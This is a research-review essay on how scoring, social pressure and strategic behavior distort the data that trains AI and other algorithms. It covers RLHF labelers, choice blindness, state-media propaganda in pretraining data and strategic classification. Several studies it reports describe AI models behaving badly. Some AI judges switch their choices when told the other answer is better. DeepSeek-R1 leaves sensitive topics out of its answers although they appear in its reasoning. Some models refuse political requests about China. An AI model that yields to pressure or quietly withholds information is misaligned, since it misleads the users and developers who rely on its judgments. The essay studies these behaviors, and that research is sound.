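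In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from other people. About half of the participants learned that their responses would train an AI that they would encounter in a later session. They rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group did. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents.

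These participants might have been giving up a little money to get better offers later. To test this, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they told one group that only other people would meet the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group did. *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, an account from the researchers' university, Washington University in St. Louis, describes similar results when nobody in the study would meet the AI.

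Self-interest mattered more in another experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022). People who knew their choices would train an algorithm affecting later participants became more generous only if the algorithm might also harm the people training it. So people may not always make sacrifices to teach an AI good behavior.

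The ultimatum experiments also leave some doubt about what caused the change. A webcam icon reminded the training groups in every round that an AI was learning from them, while the control group saw no icon. Some participants may have reacted to feeling watched. Participants also had to guess what they were teaching the AI, because nobody told them how it would use their choices.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behavior to train an AI to make fair proposals. Participants could later play again, knowing that their responses would not train an AI. Those who had trained one earlier still behaved differently, which Treiman and colleagues describe as a habit. If so, a developer cannot learn how people normally behave by having former trainers play again, and needs to test people who have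 never trained an AI.

In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that participants may not be thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment might just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examined whether people rely on intuition or calculation when they train an AI. Some participants trained an AI that would respond to their own offers in a later session. A calculating player would accept low offers, because she would get money now and teach the AI to accept low offers from her later. But across three experiments, people rejected unfair offers. This suggests that they relied more on intuition than on a plan to maximize their earnings, which counts against models that assume everyone calculates correctly when gaming an algorithm.

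In the choice model, the wish to teach is another kind of pressure, and here it pushed people toward fairness. An AI trained on these responses would learn a stricter standard of fairness than people apply when no AI is learning from them. That standard could suit a developer who wants a fair negotiator, but it would mislead one who wants to predict which offers people normally accept.

People can also teach an AI to behave badly. In 2016, Twitter users trained Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist and sexist messages, and it was offline within 16 hours. The AI's role may also affect how people behave. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) describes an ultimatum game in which people made more economically rational choices when they thought their competitor was an AI rather than a person. But in the 2023 experiments, it made no significant difference whether an offer came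 from an AI or a person, so this effect may depend on how researchers present the AI.

### Steering a music recommender

Listeners have a more practical reason to change their behavior, because what they play affects what a music service later recommends. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to see whether people act on this. They recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657, each of whom listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose all the songs at random, so differences between groups could not come from better or worse recommendations.

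Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes. Others read that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and a third group got neither message. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the group told about listening time.

Cen and colleagues also varied what people expected to gain. Half thought they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the rest thought the study was about the public's taste in music. Those expecting recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs and made 3.0 more quick skips. They also spent less time on each song, as if they were sorting the music and not just enjoying it.

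The results show that the same person could leave different data depending on what she believes about the algorithm. The extra likes may still have been sincere, because someone who knows that likes matter may press the button for songs she enjoys but would otherwise have left unmarked.

Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that the information mattered most to participants who expected to receive recommendations, which is puzzling if people were responding to it in order to improve their own recommendations. Some participants may have been following what sounded like an instruction, but that would not explain why expecting recommendations also changed behavior that the instructions never mentioned.

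Participants' comments are better evidence that some likes are insincere. One person hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Others said they ignored songs they liked, to avoid hearing too many similar ones, or used private browsing to keep a search from affecting their recommendations. About 47% described steering algorithms in everyday life, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and the question gave examples of steering.

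Steering can help or mislead a system that learns from it. The Blink-182 listener's thumbs-up misrepresented her opinion of the song but may have given the service a better idea of what she wanted next. But a company that sees more likes after changing its algorithm could wrongly conclude that its recommendations improved, when listeners may be pressing the button more often to correct recommendations they dislike.

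People who label data for AI training may have a stake in the result too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies labelers who misreport their preferences to move the final model closer to what they want. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others submit.

Suppose three labelers choose how blunt an assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Two want 4 and one wants 8. If the developer uses the average, honest answers give 5.3, but the third labeler can raise the result to 6 by answering 10. If the developer uses the median, the result stays at 4 and she gains nothing by exaggerating. The median protects against this kind of steering but not against pressure. An employee who praises the pay policy to protect her score isn't trying to influence the assistant, so she has the same reason to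 praise it under either rule.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

In the cases so far, people had a private preference that they might or might not reveal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that some of the ratings developers collect reflect no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion about. People also form opinions on the spot, so the wording of a question can change the answer.

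In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical answers differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 of these involved no real preference and 14 involved a preference formed on the spot. Because they selected the cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

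The study also included PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request to an AI is. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. This part of the study covered only seven pairs of requests, and in three of those pairs the two requests meant the same thing.

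Inconsistent raters also rated harm 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The choice of raters therefore affects the verdicts, but this result doesn't show which verdicts are right. A person who rates almost everything near 100 will look very consistent even if she pays little attention. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

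*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone reverses their choice; psychologists call the failure to notice choice blindness. The study asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then explain some of their picks. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to object 91% of the time, and many praised the answer they had rejected.

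This suggests that many choices are weakly held, and that a rater's explanation of a choice is poor evidence of why she made it. It does not mean that 91% of training labels are wrong, because a developer normally records the original choice, which the rater made before the swap.

Wu also trained reward models on deliberately mislabeled data. Swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer could easily miss the problem. But the gap between the scores for better and worse answers had already begun to shrink. A small model's gap halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong, and a larger model's halved at about 33%. Swapping the closest 30% of choices did far more damage than swapping 30% at random. Close choices are also the ones pressure is most likely to reverse, so its effects could resemble those of the more harmful swaps.

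Weak preferences and pressure need different remedies. If someone has no opinion about an exchange of greetings, asking her in private won't reveal one. A developer can detect the missing opinion by asking her the same question twice to see whether her answers differ. But an employee who always praises the pay policy to protect her score would pass that test, because pressure can make people very consistent.

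The two problems can also occur together, since annotators are scored too. Wu accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on previous work. A worker who has no opinion but needs to protect her rating has good reason to guess the answer the client wants.

### Asking in private

Developers could avoid the pressure by collecting judgments in private. A small sample may be enough if they only want to know whether there is a problem. In the pay-policy example, about 60 employees in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a pressure of −1 at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a pressure of −0.1 would take about 6,600 in each group. Small pressures would therefore be hard to measure for each question, but they matter less because they reverse only very close choices.

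A promise of privacy may not be enough. Promising encryption had no detectable effect in Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan, and employees may be just as skeptical of an employer who promises not to look. An outside organization could collect the judgments and delete the names, but employees would still have to trust it.

Keeping judgments private also doesn't stop people from wanting to teach the AI. Treiman's participants changed their behavior because they knew an AI would learn from it, not because someone might punish them. A developer could avoid this by not telling people what the data are for, but then people would have no say in how their choices are used.

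### Modeling the bias

A developer who can collect only scored choices needs outside information to estimate the pressure and subtract it. The choices alone aren't enough because a private value of 0.5 with a pressure of −1 produces the same choices as a private value of −0.5 with no pressure.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for people who misperceive outcomes and keep learning from them. Suppose an option succeeds 60% of the time, but a user fails to notice half of its successes. She behaves exactly like a user who notices every success of an option that succeeds 30% of the time. An observer who sees only their actions can never tell the two users apart.

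An observer can detect some biases by intervening. To test whether a user discounts bad results because she already believes in an option, the observer can make that option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a user with a strong enough confirmation bias will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test works under certain conditions. However, it can't detect the user who misses half the successes, because she notices failures as well as anyone does.

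Their model concerns perception rather than fear of a score, but the practical lesson is similar. To measure the pressure of being scored, a developer has to change it for some people, which again means comparing scored with unscored choices. After doing this for a sample, the developer can use a model of the bias to extend the correction to similar questions, but the correction will be wrong if the pressure on those questions is different.

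Developers can also change how annotators judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested training people and changing the question to bring their choices closer to the model the developer uses to interpret them. This could make the data easier to interpret, but an annotator trained to choose as the model predicts may no longer show what she would have preferred without the training.

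### Relying on written principles

Some developers write down principles and have an AI judge which answers follow them best, so a rater like Ana doesn't have to pick between two answers while her employer watches. But this approach moves the problem to the people who write the principles, who may also want to please an employer, a regulator or the public.

Writing preferences down is hard even without such pressure. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), an experiment found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through choices than through written prompts. As few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as a prompt did, and people often misjudged which method was more accurate. The participants were instructing an AI on their own behalf, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about principles that a company drafts and revises over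 months. Principles can also cover cases that no one has thought to ask raters about.

AI judges have biases too. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) examined AI annotators on six tasks involving tweets and found that they favored socially acceptable answers over accurate ones in several ways. They were sometimes too lenient and sometimes overcorrected. On political topics, they could turn a strong opinion into a neutral one. Replacing human raters with such a judge could therefore reproduce the caution the developer was trying to remove.

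AI judges can also change their choices under pressure. Wu tested 15 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, by having each choose between two answers and then telling it that the other was much better. Among the 13 models that received the correct version of this test, the median model switched 91% of the time. But AI judges are much easier to test than people, because a developer can give the same judge the same pair of answers with and without the pressure. The judge keeps no memory of the first attempt, whereas Ana would remember what she had said.

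## Whether language models have already absorbed speech shaped by control

Ana's company had to ask its employees for their choices, but developers who pretrain a language model mostly collect text that people wrote for other reasons. They collect too much to find out which writers felt free to say what they thought. The best evidence on how controlled speech affects models comes from political scientists who study state media, and it does not involve scoring. When a government tells newspapers what to print, researchers can often identify the resulting text, look for it in training data and test whether it changes a model's answers.

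### Official phrases in the training data

China's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to publish. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts. It adds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought, and calls the combined set "state-coordinated media".

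They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this cutoff. One thought that in 86% of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant thought this was true of 95%.

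About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The rate was higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on which one was mentioned.

Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That ratio exaggerates the difference because it includes every copy of the state's wording but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

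Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, though the researchers' list of sites was probably incomplete. Most matches shared just a few passages with a state-coordinated article. Waight and colleagues think the matches occur mainly because standard official phrases spread across the Chinese internet, which can happen without anyone ordering each writer to use them.

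Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested indirectly whether it included state-coordinated media. They picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of such media, gave commercial models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models could supply the rest. The models came close to the original wording for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The official phrases were therefore probably in the training data, but a model can reproduce a slogan without giving more favorable answers about the government behind it.

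### Adding scripted news to a model

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all three versions the same training in English to follow instructions.

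GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 political questions in Chinese with the original model's answers. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favorable to China's government than the original's almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but less so.

When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model described China as an autocratic country, as did the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democracy, and the one trained on unscripted news described it as a hybrid system.

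The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most useful part of the experiment, because both came from a controlled press and covered similar events. The figure of 6,400 is a poor guide to how much text would shift a commercial model, because Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese text to offset the new articles. The articles also came last in training, and later text tends to affect a model more.

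The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, more than to Korean. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should also depend on the language of the question.

### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that both answers in a pair appeared in the same language, then asked nine research assistants which was more favorable. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese version 75.3% of the time. For other questions they chose it 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce, so the model was not just more positive about everything in Chinese.

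When an AI judged the answers, the gap was larger for each company's bigger model. The share of comparisons in which the answer to the Chinese question was more favorable rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o, and from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

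The paper's last study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. It compares model answers in that language with answers in English, using nearly 5,000 questions. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favorable to the country's government and institutions than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, they were about as favorable as the English answers or slightly less so.

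This correlation could arise because newspapers print only praise, citizens keep their criticism to themselves, or people sincerely like their government. Each would make text in the national language more favorable to the government. The Llama experiment supports the first explanation for China, since scripted articles had more effect than other news about similar events. It does not rule out the other two, and a model trained on the text could not distinguish sincere support from support expressed out of fear.

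Companies had retired the tested models by the time the paper appeared in July 2026, so the researchers repeated their work on newer ones. The effect remained after two years of technical progress. Their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports the same pattern across 38 countries for GPT-5.5, then the latest model behind ChatGPT. In the newer models, the correlation between press freedom and favorable answers was −0.89, close to the strongest possible value of −1. These models also completed far more of the official Chinese phrases than the older ones had.

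### Who is left on the open web

China is an extreme case, and English-language text comes from many countries with a free press. But some publishers in those countries have started to keep their articles out of training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affected FineWeb, another public collection of web text. The study looked for pages from state media, including both editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC and government-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT.

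Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the rise came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady. From late 2024, the number from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking web crawlers.

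Controlled and independent state media together made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, with a peak of about 0.6% in early 2017. In 2013, a sample of 100,000 English pages would have contained about 140 from controlled outlets and 220 from independent public broadcasters. In 2025, it would have contained about 177 from controlled outlets and 13 from independent broadcasters. The controlled share rose a little, but the independent share fell much more, almost to zero.

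The percentages depend on which outlets count as controlled. Li and colleagues applied labels from 2025 to every year, and in those labels the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Voice of America, had just been reclassified from independent to controlled. With labels from 2022, the share rises from 33% to 82%. The figures also leave out private newspapers, which publish most of the news in countries such as the United States.

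State media make up a much larger share of pages in some smaller languages. In a multilingual version of the collection, they supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. A high share does not always mean propaganda, since independent public broadcasters account for all of the 7.7% in one written form of Norwegian. In Chinese the share is only 0.2%, because there is so much other text. But this method counts only pages on the outlets' own sites, so it misses official wording copied by other sites, which Waight and colleagues found a lot of.

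A model can also draw on state media after training, when it searches for documents to answer a question. Li and colleagues gave four models questions about disputed territories. Wikipedia articles brought the models' English answers closer to the reference answers in seven of eight tests. State-media articles moved them further away in eight of 16 tests and closer in two. The reference answers came from Wikipedia, which gave Wikipedia articles an advantage, so the tests are better evidence that state media change a model's answers than that state media make those answers less accurate.

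### Criticism that is missing

A publisher who blocks data collection removes speech from a model's training data without any censorship. A missing critical article has the same effect on the model whether the publisher blocked access, a censor deleted it or the writer was afraid to write it.

Removing criticism can have the same effect on a language model as adding propaganda. Suppose 100 web pages discuss a new tax, and 40 of them criticize it. If the finance ministry posts 100 copies of an approving article, the critical share falls from 40% to 20%. If critics instead take down 25 of their pages, 15 of the remaining 75 pages are critical, which is also 20%. A model that learned only these proportions would learn the same thing in both cases.

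Copied articles are easier to correct for than missing pages. Copies share their wording, so a developer can find them and delete all but one, which brings the critical share back to almost 40%. Missing pages leave nothing to search for, so a developer can notice the gap only by comparing the collection with another source that was under less pressure.

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) made a comparison of this kind before chatbots became popular. Chinese-language Wikipedia publishes edits immediately, but China has blocked it, which reduced its audience and helped a domestic rival, Baidu Baike, grow. Baidu Baike reviews edits before they appear. Yang and Roberts trained word embeddings on each encyclopedia. Embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The two sets of embeddings linked concepts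 such as democracy and freedom to different adjectives.

Developers had a practical reason to prefer the censored encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, because it was much larger and embeddings trained on it did better on some tasks. Someone who chose training data only by how well the resulting program performed could have picked it without thinking about politics.

The comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from missing criticism. The two encyclopedias have different contributors, and many of Wikipedia's live outside mainland China. Review can also change how an article describes an event, as well as whether it appears. Uncensored text is not a neutral standard either, since volunteers have opinions.

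Researchers can also use records of deleted material to find gaps. China Digital Times, a news organization, archives articles that Chinese censors have removed, so researchers can test whether a model can answer questions about their subjects. This works only for material that someone published first. Such an archive can't include the post about visas that a graduate student decided not to write, or the criticism that people never posted on Weibo.

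### Filters and deliberate rules

After pretraining, a company can still change what a model says by retraining it to give more balanced answers or having it translate every question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues accept that such steps could remove the gap between languages, but argue that this would hide a symptom of the influence on the model without removing the influence itself. In their Llama experiment, the effect persisted after the model was trained to follow instructions, though that training was not meant to correct political slant.

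Changes after pretraining can also add a slant. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged that a software change had steered its chatbot Grok toward a particular political topic. A slanted answer is therefore weak evidence about the training data unless researchers can rule out later changes.

Developers can also filter the text before training. The Latvian company Tilde did this for a model that covers 34 European languages, as Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in *TildeOpen LLM*. Tilde drew on several web collections, including CulturaX, and first blocked sites linked to Russian propaganda. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material, so the developers sorted that text into 200 topic clusters and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

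Deleting whole topics is crude because a Russian essay against the war uses many of the same keywords as propaganda for it. So the filter probably removed criticism of the Russian government along with praise. Bergmanis and colleagues report that their model performs well against other models on grammar and reading comprehension, but those tests do not show whether filtering changed its political answers. A list of banned sites would also miss official phrases that appear on ordinary sites, the main pattern in the Chinese data.

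Some models slant their answers because their developers follow political rules. Since 2023, China has required companies to restrict AI output that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with political requests that were identical except for the country. Models from Chinese developers refused much more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place.

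These models' responses also depended more on whether a request would help people organize than on whether it criticized the government. The models were more likely to refuse help with organizing people even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Training on praise from official newspapers alone probably wouldn't cause such refusals, so the pattern looks more like the result of a rule added later. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, because they could not separate the effect of training data from that of later restrictions.

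DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, gives partial evidence of the difference. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked it to comment on 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive. For 72 of them, words from the topic appeared in the reasoning but none appeared in the answer. This never happened with 20 topics that were not sensitive in China. Counting words is a rough method, since an answer can discuss a topic in other terms. But in these cases the model had at least some information about the topic and left it out, so missing training data probably didn't cause the omission.

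### From state media to people with scores

None of this research tested people adapting to a score. A newspaper that prints a script knows exactly which words the government wants, while Ana had to guess what her interview software would reward. The newspaper is also public, whereas Ana's interview, CV and staff chat messages are normally private, so a program that collects public web pages would not find them unless somebody posted or sold them.

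Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text on a subject and repeats its main ideas in consistent wording. They also expect more influence in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. Text other than propaganda also fits this description. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules from 59 countries, they found signs that public health agencies influence models too.

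Speech that people adapt to a score meets these conditions only in part. Applicants who copy the same job advertisement use consistent wording, but those who guess at hidden criteria may not. English also has so much text on most subjects that the writing of a modest number of cautious people would be hard to notice. A score would be much more likely to affect what models learn if millions of people knew about it, it rewarded particular public statements, and it operated in a small language.

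The spread of official phrases across ordinary Chinese websites is the closest parallel to conformity under scoring. Some writers may have believed the phrases, some may have used them to stay safe, and others may have copied the usual way of writing about politics. If a score rewarded certain phrases in public posts, those phrases could spread in the same way, even to people who had never seen the score.

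Here too, an effect can be small on average but large on some subjects. Official wording appeared in fewer than one in 60 documents overall, but in almost one in four documents on some political subjects. If scoring has affected training data, the effect is probably also concentrated on certain subjects, such as strikes, where people think giving an opinion could harm them.

### Models and users who learn from each other

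Language models also influence people, who then write the text that later models learn from. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this loop can make a population settle on false beliefs that are then hard to change. If they are right, the caution people learned while being scored could persist after the scoring ends. A model trained on cautious text would suggest cautious wording to new writers, and the next model would learn from their writing.

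Their mathematical model has a group of users and one AI, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone keeps collecting evidence of their own. The AI combines what the users believe and reports the result, and each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own earlier opinion. She therefore counts her evidence twice. The AI learns her new, more confident opinion, and the cycle repeats. The group locks in a false answer if

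number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the number of users times the two weights is 1.21, so old evidence counts 21% more each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. Early opinions then outweigh anything people learn later. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, so old evidence fades and the group eventually finds the right answer.

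A group of 100 users meets the condition with weights only slightly above 0.1. But an AI with more users may give each of them less weight. If it gave each of a million users a millionth of the weight, they would have to trust the AI more than themselves for lock-in to occur. "False" here also means anything other than exactly the right number. The proof shows that the group has no chance of settling on that number, but it could settle very close to it.

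Qiu, He and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate forum. In every round, the copies consulted an "authority" that was presented to them as an expert in the subject but actually summarized their own opinions. On all four subjects tested, the group ended up near one extreme. The copies had instructions about how far to trust the authority and received no new outside evidence, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen but is weak evidence of whether people would behave this way.

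The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu, He and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5.

They then checked whether the trend changed when a new version of a model arrived, since each new version had probably learned from more recent human data. The trend turned downward at all three updates they could study. They also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the downturn wasn't just due to a change in who was using the site. All six of their measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

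These results fit the hypothesis but give it little support. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides the age of its training data, and people may ask it for different things because it is better at some tasks. Qiu, He and colleagues say they are not certain why variety dropped. They also measured which ideas people mentioned, not what people thought of them, so two users who argued opposite sides of a question would have looked alike.

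## Whether scoring rules should be published, hidden or limited

Nobody told Ana how the interview software scored applicants. If the employer had published a formula that scored facial expressions, she could have complained about it. She could also have practiced smiling to raise her score, and so could applicants who knew nothing about data analysis.

People who want scoring rules published argue that people can't contest a rule, or work toward meeting it, unless they know what it is. Those who want rules hidden reply that publishing one tells people how to game it. Others would limit scoring itself, because some scores would be unfair even if everyone understood them.

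An organization can also disclose just part of a rule, such as the existence of a score, which facts it counts, or how many points each fact is worth. People who are afraid of hurting their scores may need much less information than people who want to game them. A French benefit recipient who is told that CNAF's formula ignores phone calls, and believes it, can call for help without worrying about her score, while someone who wants to cheat learns little.

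### When secrecy backfires

People who can't see a scoring rule still try to work it out by comparing results with friends or reading advice online. In Germany, a campaign collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit bureau.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a lender that sets its bar high enough to allow for gaming and then keeps the rule secret. They measure what the secrecy costs the lender:

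price of opacity = error rate when applicants respond to a guess − error rate when they respond to the real rule

If the price is above zero, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

If a lender hides its bar, a small misunderstanding about it can shut out many good customers. In the earlier loan example, tricks cost $20 a point and a loan was worth $1,000, so a published bar of 650 let in exactly the creditworthy applicants, those who started at 600 or above. Now suppose the lender hides the bar and everyone thinks it is 645. Creditworthy applicants who start between 600 and 644 buy just enough points to reach 645, and the lender rejects them all. It also rejects those who start between 645 and 649, who thought they were already safe. With one applicant at every score, the lender loses 50 good customers because of a five-point mistake. If everyone had guessed 655 instead,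 it would have lost only the five who started between 600 and 604, who would have given up.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in their model, hiding the rule can change results only by turning acceptances into rejections. Secrecy therefore makes the lender more accurate only if most of the newly rejected applicants would have defaulted. They also prove that secrecy must reduce accuracy if it changes the results of more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong. For example, if the published rule is wrong about 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the results of more than 10%, it can correct errors for at most 5% of applicants and must create new errors for more than 5%.

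They tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, with simulated applicants who inferred the rule from other people's results. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few results, and by about 4 points even when each saw 4,096 results. When applicants saw few results, roughly half of the deserving applicants who would have got a loan under a published rule were turned away under the hidden one. One simulated applicant would have got a loan if she had left her application alone, but she changed it because the lender had refused nearly everyone she knew, and she was refused.

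These results support publishing scoring rules so that people don't have to guess them, especially people with few contacts to learn from. They are weaker evidence against secrecy in general, because every simulated applicant was willing to game the rule and the lender had set a stricter approval standard in anticipation of gaming. An ordinary rule that few people try to game could work well in secret. The test also used Prosper's own risk ratings, rather than repayment records, to decide who deserved a loan.

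Secrecy can also make it harder for an institution to learn. In Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, applicants see only past rules, as when a university publishes last year's cutoff scores but not this year's. They respond to an average of the old rules in which each rule counts *γ* times as much as the one that followed it. Compared with publishing the current rule, this can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by roughly

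1 / (1 − γ) or k

depending on the circumstances. Here *k* is the largest number of different kinds of applicant who can make themselves look the same. If *γ* is 0.9, the first factor is 10.

Hidden rules are a problem partly because they lead people to make pointless changes. An applicant who can see that she has no chance of meeting a published rule can leave her application as it is, so the university sees what she is really like. If the rule is hidden, she may change her application in the hope of getting in. The university then can't tell which kind of applicant it rejected, and it learns from the altered application when it writes its next rule. However, Shao and colleagues study the worst possible sequence of applicants, so a typical university might make far fewer extra mistakes.

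### Giving manipulable data less weight

A designer can also reduce the reward for gaming a rule. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik prove that a designer who cares only about accuracy should give manipulable data less weight than the data seem to justify.

Suppose a search engine ranks websites using one number, and *β* is the weight it puts on that number. Site owners inflate the number more when the weight is higher. If the ability to game is unrelated to a site's true relevance, the model gives

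average squared error = (1 − β)² + kβ⁴

The first part is the error from paying too little attention to real differences between sites. The second is the error from gaming, and *k* now measures how much sites differ in their ability to game. (The error is in units of the variance in true relevance.)

Suppose *k* is 0.875. Before anyone games the ranking, the weight that best fits the data is 1, but once site owners respond to that weight, the error is 0.88. If the search engine keeps refitting the weight to new data, the weight settles at 0.7, where the error is 0.30. Lowering it to 0.6 reduces the error to 0.27. This works because a weight of 0.7 already fits the data, so a small cut does little harm to the fit but still reduces gaming.

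The designer then has to keep the weight at 0.6. Sites game less at that weight and the number becomes more informative, so refitting the weight to new data would raise it to about 0.75. Automatic retraining would eventually bring it back to 0.7. Competition also creates pressure to raise the weight, because a bank that underuses credit data loses business to banks that use it fully. Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention could help in such markets.

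This remedy is aimed at gaming. It might also reduce silence, since people have less reason to hide a fact that counts for little, but only if they know how little it counts.

### Paying Kenyans to game a score

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a similar idea on real people. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that decide whom to lend to by analyzing how applicants use their phones. The researchers built an app that collected the same kind of data and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants for using their phones like a particular type of person.

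The researchers first measured how hard it was to change each behavior. In some weeks, they offered participants a payment for a particular behavior, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for every text sent, up to a limit. They varied the behavior and the payment at random and compared the results with weeks without an incentive. For each extra US cent per action, people sent about 25 more texts, but called only about 0.5 more people during working hours. From such responses, the researchers estimated that changing the number of outgoing calls was about 17 times as hard as changing the number of outgoing texts by the same amount.

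People also differed in how easily they could game the app. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. In Frankel and Kartik's model, this kind of gap makes scores less informative.

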